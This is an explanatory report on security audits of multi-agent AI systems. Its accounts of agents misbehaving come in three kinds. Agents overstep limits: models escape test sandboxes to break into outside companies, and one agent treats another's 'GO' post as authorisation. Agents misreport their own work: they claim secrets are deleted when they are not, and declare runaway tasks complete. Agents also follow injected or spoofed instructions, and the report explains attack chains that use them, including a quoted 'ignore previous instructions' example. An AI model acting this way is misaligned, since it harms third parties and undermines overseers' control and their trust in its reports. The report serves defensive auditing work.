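# Non-destructive security audits of multi-agent AI systems and how their findings are scored

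## What is being audited, and what do the basic terms mean?

In a non-destructive security audit of a multi-agent AI system, an auditor looks for weaknesses that an attacker could use against a group of AI agents working together, and tries not to damage the data or services those agents handle. This is difficult because the most convincing way to prove a weakness is to carry out the attack, which often causes the harm the owner wants to prevent. Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security, where some terms have exact meanings but others, especially "audit" and "red team", have several.

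### Agents, and how several work together

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, tools and usually a memory. The owner's instructions set out the agent's job and its limits. The tools are ordinary software that the model can call, for example to search a database or send an email. The memory is text kept from one task to the next. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, adds to this list outside data sources, planning workflows and the privileges that let the agent act on other systems.

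An agent works in a loop. The software around the model gathers the instructions, the task and any relevant memory into one text, called the prompt, and passes it to the model. The model writes a continuation. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Each tool runs with some account's permissions, so a model that only produces text can still delete a file or send a payment.

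Ordinary software executes instructions that a programmer fixed beforehand, whereas an agent interprets its input and chooses what to do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws this contrast in its *Agent Security RFI* and concludes that an organisation must trust an agent's judgment as well as its execution. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context changes. An auditor therefore learns less from one failed attack on an agent than from one on a conventional program.

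A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass work and messages to one another. Usually one of them, the orchestrator, divides a task and delegates the parts. Agents may also share a memory, where one agent can read what another wrote earlier. They may hold delegated credentials, which are keys or tokens that let an agent act on behalf of its owner or another agent. According to *Agentic AI addendum background*, a page by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, the orchestration layer also governs the use of tools and is the place for human oversight. If an attacker deceives the orchestrator, some of the system's controls may fail too.

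*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that security is a property of the whole system of models, orchestrators, tools and data, and cannot be determined by examining any one model. Untrusted data that enters during a single tool call may cause harm several components later. An audit of a multi-agent system therefore has to cover the connections between components as well as the agents.

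### Prompt injection and trust boundaries

Prompt injection means planting text in an agent's input that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction from its owner. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for an interview. This is called indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes a document that the system later reads.

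David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by building queries that send commands and data to the database separately, so the data never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop them altogether.

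The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the main security risks of language-model applications. Prompt injection came first for the third year running in the August 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The number of recorded incidents is still fairly low, so the ranking reflects practitioners' judgment more than a count of losses. OWASP (2025) cites one real case, EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts caused an AI assistant to leak data unnoticed.

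How much an injection matters depends on what the agent can do. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to act for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and endorses the design rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a model that reads mail from strangers should not have access to a company's payment tools, because the company would not give strangers that access.

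The rule directs attention to trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parties with different authority. An email from a stranger crosses a trust boundary when it reaches a company's agent. So does a message between two agents if the receiving agent can do things the sending agent cannot.

### The refund desk

The refund desk of an online shop can serve as an invented example. An intake agent reads customers' email, and a records agent reads orders. An orchestrator decides what each request needs and delegates the work. A payments agent can issue refunds of up to $500. All four share one memory.

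An auditor who has studied this design suspects that a stranger could get money out of it in four steps:

1. A hostile email steers the intake agent.
2. The intake agent writes a false note to the shared memory, for instance that a supervisor has approved a refund.
3. The orchestrator takes the note as a staff instruction.
4. The payments agent pays.

An attack chain is a sequence like this one, in which each step, or link, makes the next possible and the last does the harm. The intake agent reads strangers' mail and has no payment tool, as the rule about privileges requires, but the shared memory defeats this precaution. The stranger's words reach the orchestrator as a note from another agent, and the note may not show that they came from an email. An auditor who inspected only the intake agent or only the payments agent might find nothing wrong, because some weaknesses exist only between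 agents.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe similar attacks in hypothetical scenarios. In one, an attacker compromises a support system's scheduling component, exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In another, the attacker works through a trusted procurement agent, and the logs look legitimate because a legitimate agent performed every action in them. The refund desk's payment log would likewise record an ordinary refund, issued by the agent whose job is to issue refunds.

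### Vulnerabilities, findings and severity

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the standard American guide, includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. On the refund desk, the lack of a rule requiring a person to confirm unusual refunds would be a vulnerability. Ghosh and colleagues extend the term to weaknesses in how components fit together, and they distinguish it from threat, harm and risk. A threat is an adversary's goal, which here is to obtain a refund they are not owed. Harm is the loss that results, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

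Two public catalogues give security flaws standard names. A CVE identifier (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) names one particular flaw, normally in a product that many organisations use, while a CWE number (Common Weakness Enumeration) names a class of flaw. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use both in *AGENTLENS*, which describes an automated auditing tool they built and ran on five popular open-source coding agents. One of these agents, Aider, has a mode in which one model draws up a plan and a second model edits the code to follow it. A setting in Aider switches off the check on the first model's output before the second acts on it. The researchers classify this as CWE-693, protection mechanism failure. They confirmed 44 vulnerabilities across the five agents, and 12 of these have received CVE identifiers, including CVE-2026-10174.

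The refund desk's chain would probably never get a CVE identifier, because it arises from how one shop put its agents together and nobody else runs that desk. It could still get a CWE number, such as CWE-441, which covers the confused deputy. If the fault were in a commercial product the shop had installed, a CVE identifier would be appropriate, since other customers would need to know.

A finding is one reported weakness, together with its evidence, severity and a suggested fix. Severity covers how much harm the weakness would cause if exploited and how easy it is to exploit. Auditors commonly score it from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Severity is separate from the auditor's confidence that the weakness exists, though readers can easily confuse the two. A flaw that would let someone empty the shop's account is severe even if the only evidence for it is one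 ambiguous log entry.

Auditors can't always confirm a suspected flaw, even with the full source code. Lv and colleagues had that access for the five agents they tested, and their tool derived an average of 14 candidate attack paths for each. It confirmed about 63 per cent of these paths by triggering the flaw in a running agent. The rest looked plausible in the code but did not lead to a confirmed violation. This rate is a reason to be cautious about a report of four plausible links on a refund desk, though it comes from coding tools and may not apply to a customer-service system.

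### Audits, penetration tests, red-team exercises and benchmarks

An audit assesses whether a system's controls are adequate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *security audit* as an independent review of a system's records and activities that checks compliance with policy, detects breaches and recommends changes. Its *audit* entry adds that the review is systematic and documented, and that it measures the evidence against stated criteria. The auditor may belong to the organisation or come from outside.

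These definitions emphasize reading documents, but an audit of agents also requires testing. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish examination, which means studying documents, settings and logs, from testing, which means running the system and comparing what it does with what it should do. An audit of the refund desk uses both. The auditor gets wide access, ideally to the source code, prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and guardrails (the built-in checks that block forbidden actions), as Lv and colleagues assume for their auditor. The audit produces a set of findings. Lv and colleagues audit agents before release in a controlled test environment, so they can trigger every flaw they find. The refund desk's auditor cannot do this because the desk is already serving customers.

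In a penetration test, the testers imitate real attackers to find ways around a system's defences. They often launch real attacks on real systems and data. Scarfone and colleagues note that most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. The testers may start as outsiders with no inside knowledge, or with an ordinary user's account. They deliver a route that they have shown to work, which on the refund desk they could do by actually receiving a refund.

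A red-team exercise is broader. NIST, in its *red team exercise* entry, defines it as a simulated attempt, in realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, which assesses the organisation as well as its computers. At the shop, it could test whether anyone notices a run of odd refunds, and how soon. The defenders may not know that the exercise is on. The output describes how far the attackers got and how the staff responded, and isn't meant to list every weakness. AI researchers use "red teaming" more narrowly, to mean sending hostile prompts to a model to see whether it misbehaves.

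A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems or to track one over time. Running one may require only the ability to send prompts. The result is a number, often an attack success rate, which is the share of repeated attempts at an attack that succeed. Measuring such a rate takes many runs, and a shop would not accept thousands of hostile emails at its live refund desk. Ghosh and colleagues released a dataset of 10,796 recorded runs from their tests of one research assistant, including 2,596 security runs without defences and 2,600 with them.

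A good score for the model would not show that the system is secure either. Lv and colleagues point out that a harmless-looking reply can set off an insecure operation in the software around the model, while a guardrail may stop a harmful reply before it has any effect. The note about a supervisor's approval is an example of the first problem. It is polite and unremarkable, so a test for offensive or dangerous replies would pass it.

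### What "non-destructive" promises

An auditor who calls an audit non-destructive promises not to damage or lose the owner's data, interrupt the service, or cause the harm under investigation. No auditor can promise to have no effect at all. Scarfone and colleagues treat intrusiveness as a scale on which each organisation must choose its own limit. Reading documents and logs typically leaves a system unchanged, but they still want trained administrators to retrieve the files, in case someone accidentally alters or deletes a setting. Any direct interaction with a running system could halt it unexpectedly. Penetration testing carries a higher risk, which experienced testers can reduce but not eliminate.

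Even probes at the lower end of the scale can have side effects when the system contains agents. If an auditor sends the refund desk a harmless test email, the intake agent may write a note about it to the shared memory, where the other agents will find it. The choice between probes that only read and probes that leave a harmless, removable mark depends partly on side effects like this one.

Security testers have an established way to show that damage is possible without causing it. Scarfone and colleagues explain that in some covert tests, the testers agree to stop once a certain kind of damage is "achievable as a next step". Such limits belong in the rules of engagement, a written agreement made before the work begins that sets out what the testers may and may not touch and when they must stop. For the refund desk, the main limit is that the auditor may not move money. Even a one-cent refund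 to the auditor's own account would break the agreement. The auditor can look for evidence on each of the first three links, but must make the case for the fourth without a payment.

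## Which weaknesses appear only when agents work together?

Each agent in a multi-agent system can pass its own security tests while the system as a whole stays open to attack. This usually happens because one agent trusts another's output more than it should. Attackers can exploit this in several ways, and an auditor has to look for different evidence of each.

### Injected text relayed from agent to agent

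*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a defence that works for one agent also works for several. The defence, CaMeL, splits an agent into two models. One sees only the user's instruction and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no tools. A hostile email can therefore distort a summary, but it can't add an action to the program.

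Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL. A user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The planted text did not change the database agent's plan or the orchestrator's. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treats every message from the orchestrator as its user's instruction. The notification agent then added the email to its plan. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to the next.

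They also prove that the problem is general in systems where one agent calls another as a tool. If any tool returns untrusted data, there is a user request that will make one agent read that data and then include it in an instruction to another agent. The proof assumes that users can ask for such sequences of actions, which is true of most useful systems. The researchers propose sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the data never reaches the model that plans the receiving agent's actions.

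Protecting the agents individually still helps a great deal. The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with each agent protected, and none with the boundaries protected as well. Every attack that got past the individual protection used boundary laundering. Without any protection, 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect only the attacks in their benchmark, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

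*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman et al., 2025) showed that hostile web pages and files could hijack the communication between agents and make a system run an attacker's code. The security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in pajaMAS, a public set of demonstrations described in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025). In the simplest demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a web page. Text on the page leads the web-browsing agent to pass work to a code-running agent, which runs the attacker's program. According to Trail of Bits, such attacks can succeed even when an individual agent recognises the text as unsafe. Tests of a model on its own can also be misleading. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), GPT-4o appeared cautious when working alone on a code-execution task, but multi-agent set-ups raised the risk and reversed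 some of the single-agent results.

Injected text doesn't always spread. In a group chat described in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract a secret mostly failed, and when one agent did reveal it, the two others did not repeat it. In a separate test with an orchestrator and sub-agents, a prompt that failed in all five trials succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times. *AgentWorm* (2026), which measured attacks that spread themselves between agents, also found that retries made the models less resistant.

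An auditor would therefore trace every place where one agent's output enters another agent's instructions, and check whether the text is still labeled with its source. Shared memory is one of these places, as on the refund desk.

### A privileged agent acting for an unprivileged one

In a multi-agent system, the confused deputy is often an agent that follows instructions from another agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with a third-party search agent and a trusted agent that controls a smart lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, but its messages led the lock agent to act on its behalf. Hostile text in the search results could have the same effect, even if the search agent was not malicious from the start. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) attributes this kind of failure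 to implicit trust, in which agents accept instructions or summaries from each other without checking the sender's authority.

Attacks through messages between agents can succeed even when each agent has only the tools its role requires, as is usually advised. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this restriction and other defences on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents, using 14 types of attack with 50 hostile inputs for each. Restricting the tools stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time with or without the restriction. An agent can still misuse a tool that it is supposed to have, as the refund desk's payments agent would.

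Attacks using text from outside tools and documents succeeded even more often, at 43 per cent. These rates are probably too high for current systems because Paul and Nandy used models from 2024, reworked inputs that failed in early rounds, and reported the highest rate among three models for each type of attack.

An auditor can look for these weaknesses by starting with the agents that have powerful tools and tracing back to everyone and everything that can send them a request, directly or through another agent. Under the Trail of Bits checklist, the auditor identifies the agents most exposed to outside content, the agents that can change the most, and the path that connects them. The auditor then looks for a check on that path that does not depend on a model's judgment.

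### Permissions lost or widened in delegation

A user's permission often comes with a limit, such as "read these but change nothing", and that limit can be lost when one agent hands work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request. The credential identifies the agent but doesn't show whether the user authorised a payment.

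Common software for building agents does little to prevent this by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The frameworks had no built-in way to confine a hijacked agent and left this to the developer. The protocol ties each credential to one server and keeps it short-lived, but it does not narrow permissions at each hand-over. They tested only LangGraph. For CrewAI and AutoGen they read the code, and for the protocol they read the specification.

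They also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions when every agent shared one broad credential, but only 1.5 on average when each delegation narrowed the permissions to the task. The first figure follows from the set-up, since the shared credential covered everything. The researchers also work for a company that sells this kind of protection. The more useful result is that narrow permissions limit the possible damage to what the task allows, however large the system grows.

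Without attacking anything, an auditor can compare what the user authorised with the credentials that each agent in the chain holds. This is harder when some agents belong to other organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings: systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The auditor should record where the client's control ends, because the client may be unable to fix a weakness beyond that point.

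### "Agents of Chaos": eleven cases from live agents

Most of the experiments above used short tasks in controlled settings. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead ran agents continuously and let twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks in February 2026. The six named agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each had its own virtual machine, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord, and the researchers also had the agents set up email accounts. The agents could run any command in a shell (a text interface to the operating system) and edit their own instructions.

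The study reports eleven cases:

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Disproportionate response | An agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret |
| 2. Obeying non-owners | Agents carried out most requests from strangers, and one handed over a list of 124 emails |
| 3. Sensitive information | An agent refused to give out a Social Security number, then disclosed the whole email that contained it |
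| 4. Looping | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days |
| 5. Denial of service | About ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed a mail server |
| 6. Provider values | A model provider's service cut off replies on politically sensitive topics |
| 7. Agent harm | A researcher used guilt to make an agent delete memories and stop serving other people |
| 8. Owner spoofing | An agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name |
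| 9. Knowledge sharing | One agent taught another how to download research papers |
| 10. Agent corruption | An agent followed hostile rules in a document that a stranger could edit |
| 11. Libel | An agent emailed a false accusation to its contacts |

In most of these cases a person manipulated a single agent. Agents passed things to one another mainly in cases 4, 9 and 10. Sometimes they passed on something harmless, such as the downloading skill in case 9, but they could pass on an unsafe practice in the same way.

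The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they were looking for counterexamples and did not try to estimate failure rates. Their results can't be used to calculate a rate because they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The agents also had far more freedom than agents in a customer-service system normally have.

The researchers also describe five attempts that failed. In one, a researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, but the agent decoded them and refused. In another, one agent warned a second that a researcher's request looked like manipulation, and the two agents agreed to be more careful. Communication between agents can therefore spread caution as well as attacks.

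### Identity spoofing between agents

In case 8, a researcher changed their Discord name to match the owner's. The agent noticed at first because the researcher's permanent account ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There the agent accepted the researcher as the owner and followed instructions to delete its memory and settings files and reassign administrative access.

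The impostor here was a person, but agents can fall for similar tricks from each other. Paul and Nandy found that messages imitating the format of system instructions succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts. In case 4 of *Agents of Chaos*, an agent mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, and posted its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy.

In Paul and Nandy's tests, digitally signing messages and recording who had contributed to them cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. The record of contributors matters because a signature alone proves only which agent sent a message. If an email hijacks the refund desk's intake agent, that agent can still send a false note with a valid signature.

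An auditor would ask how each agent identifies a sender, and would be suspicious if the agent relies on a display name or the wording of the message. The check also has to work in a new session, when the agent remembers nothing about earlier attempts.

### Poisoned shared memory

Memory lets an attacker inject an instruction during one request and cause harm during a later one. In one pajaMAS demonstration, the web-browsing agent reads a page and stores a false "user preference" about what to do when it finds code, with no other effect at the time. Later, the user asks about a different page that contains code, and the agent sends the code to be run without asking for confirmation. A tester who starts each test with an empty memory would miss this attack.

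The attacker may need to write to the memory only once. In case 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could edit the document at any time. The researcher later added "holidays" on which the agent was to behave in particular ways. Following these rules, the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server when the document listed them as banned. It then shared the link with another agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

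For each memory, an auditor would record who can write to it, who reads it, and whether each entry shows its original source. Saved links need particular attention because the content behind them can change after someone has approved it. A memory that accepts only a few fixed values is a good sign. Trail of Bits gives the example of a weather system that can store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as a preference, so the memory cannot hold an instruction.

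### Cascading errors and false reports

A mistake can also grow as agents build on each other's work. In Paul and Nandy's system, 28 per cent of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination succeeded. These attacks sent tasks to the wrong agent, corrupted the combined result or kept a compromised task running.

Loops make the problem worse. In one pajaMAS demonstration, the code-running agent can create web pages, and the web-browsing agent can read them and be led to call the code-running agent again. In case 4 of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. The agents used about 60,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) over at least nine days, and one set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely.

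A second agent's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right, especially if both rely on the same source. In one failed attack in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. But they confirmed their decision by messaging the Discord account that the researcher had said was compromised, and each took the other's agreement as support. If someone really had stolen the account, the same check would still have reassured the agents.

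Agents also reported successes that did not match the state of the system. In case 1, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its local email setup, then said that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the email program. In case 7, an agent said that it had erased a record of someone, but the details remained in its current conversation. In case 4, an agent turned a short monitoring task into two background programs with no stopping condition, then declared the set-up complete.

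In a multi-agent system, one agent may act on another's false report. An auditor would look for loops, limits on how long tasks can run, and points where the orchestrator accepts that a task is "done" without checking. The auditor should also check an agent's account against the mailbox, database or list of running programs.

A security check can also miss an attack because of where it is placed. In another pajaMAS demonstration, the web-browsing agent screens web pages for hostile instructions, but the attack gets through because the instruction is in the web address that the user pastes in. Trail of Bits therefore recommends placing security checks in the orchestration layer, where they cover every route between agents.

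### Checklists for an audit

The usual checklist for these weaknesses is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. It is separate from OWASP's list for language-model applications. OWASP gives each category a code that auditors can cite in a finding:

| Code | Category | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile text redirects an agent |
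| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively |
| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Credentials let an agent act beyond its intended scope |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons components that agents load as they run |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads an agent to run code |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted content changes an agent's later behaviour |
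| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve something harmful |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent pursues its own course or conceals what it does |

The list helps an auditor notice a missing test, but an attack chain can cross several categories. On the refund desk, the hostile email belongs under ASI01, the false note under ASI06 and the orchestrator's misplaced trust under ASI07. An auditor who checks one category at a time could record three modest findings and miss that together they lead to a payment.

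A much longer catalogue, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026), lists 193 threats in nine categories. Four of the categories match mechanisms described above: injection, poisoned memory, misplaced trust, and doubtful identity or origin. The other five cover leaked data, the link between agents and their tools, workflow design, timing and monitoring, and non-determinism (varying behaviour from the same input). In one of the threats, an approval screen may show a person only the first agent's harmless-sounding request, but approving it also triggers a payment by a second agent and a database change by a third.

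Nguyen and colleagues scored sixteen security frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the Top 10, came first with 65.3 per cent. On average, the frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). Five threats were not covered by any framework.

Nguyen and colleagues also say that no framework covers a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's overall score of 65.3 per cent. That figure may be the average score as a share of the maximum, in which case it does not mean that OWASP covers 65.3 per cent of the threats. The researchers also used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, and a single certified specialist in agentic AI carried out the first review. Their list is therefore more useful as a source of questions for an auditor than as a measure of which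 threats matter most.

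## How can a security test do damage, and what rules limit it?

Even a careful security test can do damage, sometimes to outsiders. In 2026 four AI companies disclosed that models under test had entered the computers of outside organisations.

### Kinds of damage

A test can delete or alter data. Suppose the auditor asks the refund desk's records agent, which should only read orders, to overwrite one. If the agent complies, the test reveals a serious weakness, but the shop loses the original record of that order.

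A test that only reads data can also do harm. An auditor who gets the records agent to show a stranger's order has exposed that customer's address. Copies may remain in the agent's conversation log, the auditor's screenshots and the records of the company that supplies the language model.

Tests can also interrupt a service or run up a bill. One email may set off dozens of model calls, and a loop like the nine-day one in *Agents of Chaos* keeps costing money until somebody notices it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training and evaluation runs overloaded an internal software service and caused an outage on July 4, 2026.

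If a test email leads an agent to save a note in the refund desk's shared memory, that note may still influence real cases the following week. Deleting the email does not delete the note or any summary another agent has made of it.

Effects outside the system are the hardest to reverse. The refund desk can email customers and instruct a payment company, and the shop cannot take back an email once it is sent.

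### Why agents make tests riskier

An agent may respond differently each time it receives the same probe, so a probe that is harmless on the first run may do damage on a later one. If a probe has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an unwanted action, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such action in 200 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Auditors need many runs to measure an attack success rate, but each additional run increases this risk.

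The agent that receives the probe may not be the one that does the damage. The auditor may label an email to the refund desk as a test, but the intake agent and the orchestrator both rewrite the message before it reaches the payments agent, and either could drop the label.

Agents also take actions that nobody suggested. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), by ZwillGen, an American law firm that tests such systems, describes an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant tried out a cancellation function on another member's place, in effect running its own destructive probe. The cancellation worked, and the assistant's user moved up one position on the waiting list.

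### Models that left their tests in 2026

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. They switch off some of the safeguards that released models have, because these would hide what the model can do. With those safeguards off, the exercise is safe only if the model cannot reach anything beyond the practice machine.

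Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that this condition had failed three times. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, which its first search had missed. Irregular, an outside evaluator, had built the environments in all four cases. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

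| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model chose a plan that ran through a public software repository | A malicious package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
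| Internal research model | The practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | The model broke into an unrelated company's systems and downloaded files |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model disabled its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | The model changed a third party's settings and read one person's private information |

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The first three cases came from six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, so a short trial could easily have passed without incident. Checking the network connection before the exercises began would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

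In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to think that everything they met was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its own incident one at a time, it judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions.

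Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with small changes, and the results are the most useful part of the assessment for anyone writing rules for a test. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unmodified reruns. Evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. This model's behaviour depended on permission, and the original prompts had not said which systems it could touch.

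However, such instructions can become less effective after a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but when Anthropic reran that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When the instructions gave it an approved way to abandon a broken task, it gave up in every rerun, within four turns of losing its target.

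Meta confirmed a similar case in August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said it was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). It is less clear what damage the model did. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective.

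In May, Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers during another Irregular test, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The incident became public in September. Three competing developers had thus relied on the same supplier to keep their tests isolated, and apparently none of them had checked the isolation well enough.

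In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got around the network restrictions on their test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software inside it. They reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They were looking for answers to a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

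The message board turned separate test runs into an unplanned multi-agent system. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The refund desk's orchestrator would make a similar mistake if it accepted a note claiming that a supervisor had given approval.

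OpenAI's staff had chances to intervene. An internal team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

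Some tests need internet access, so closing the connection is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### Testing tools that an attacker can take over

All these models were being tested, but many auditors now also use agents to run the tests. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) showed in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* that this creates a different danger. They examined 12 popular open-source tools that use language models to look for security flaws, assuming an attacker who controls the system under test and knows nothing about the tester.

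In 10 of the 12 tools, such an attacker could take over the tester's computer, even though most of the tools ran their commands in an isolated container. The researchers had also turned on each tool's strongest optional protections. The attack began with material on the target that misled the agent into running the attacker's code. It needed no explicit injected instructions and worked almost every time, even with frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Weak separation between the tool's components then let the attacker move further.

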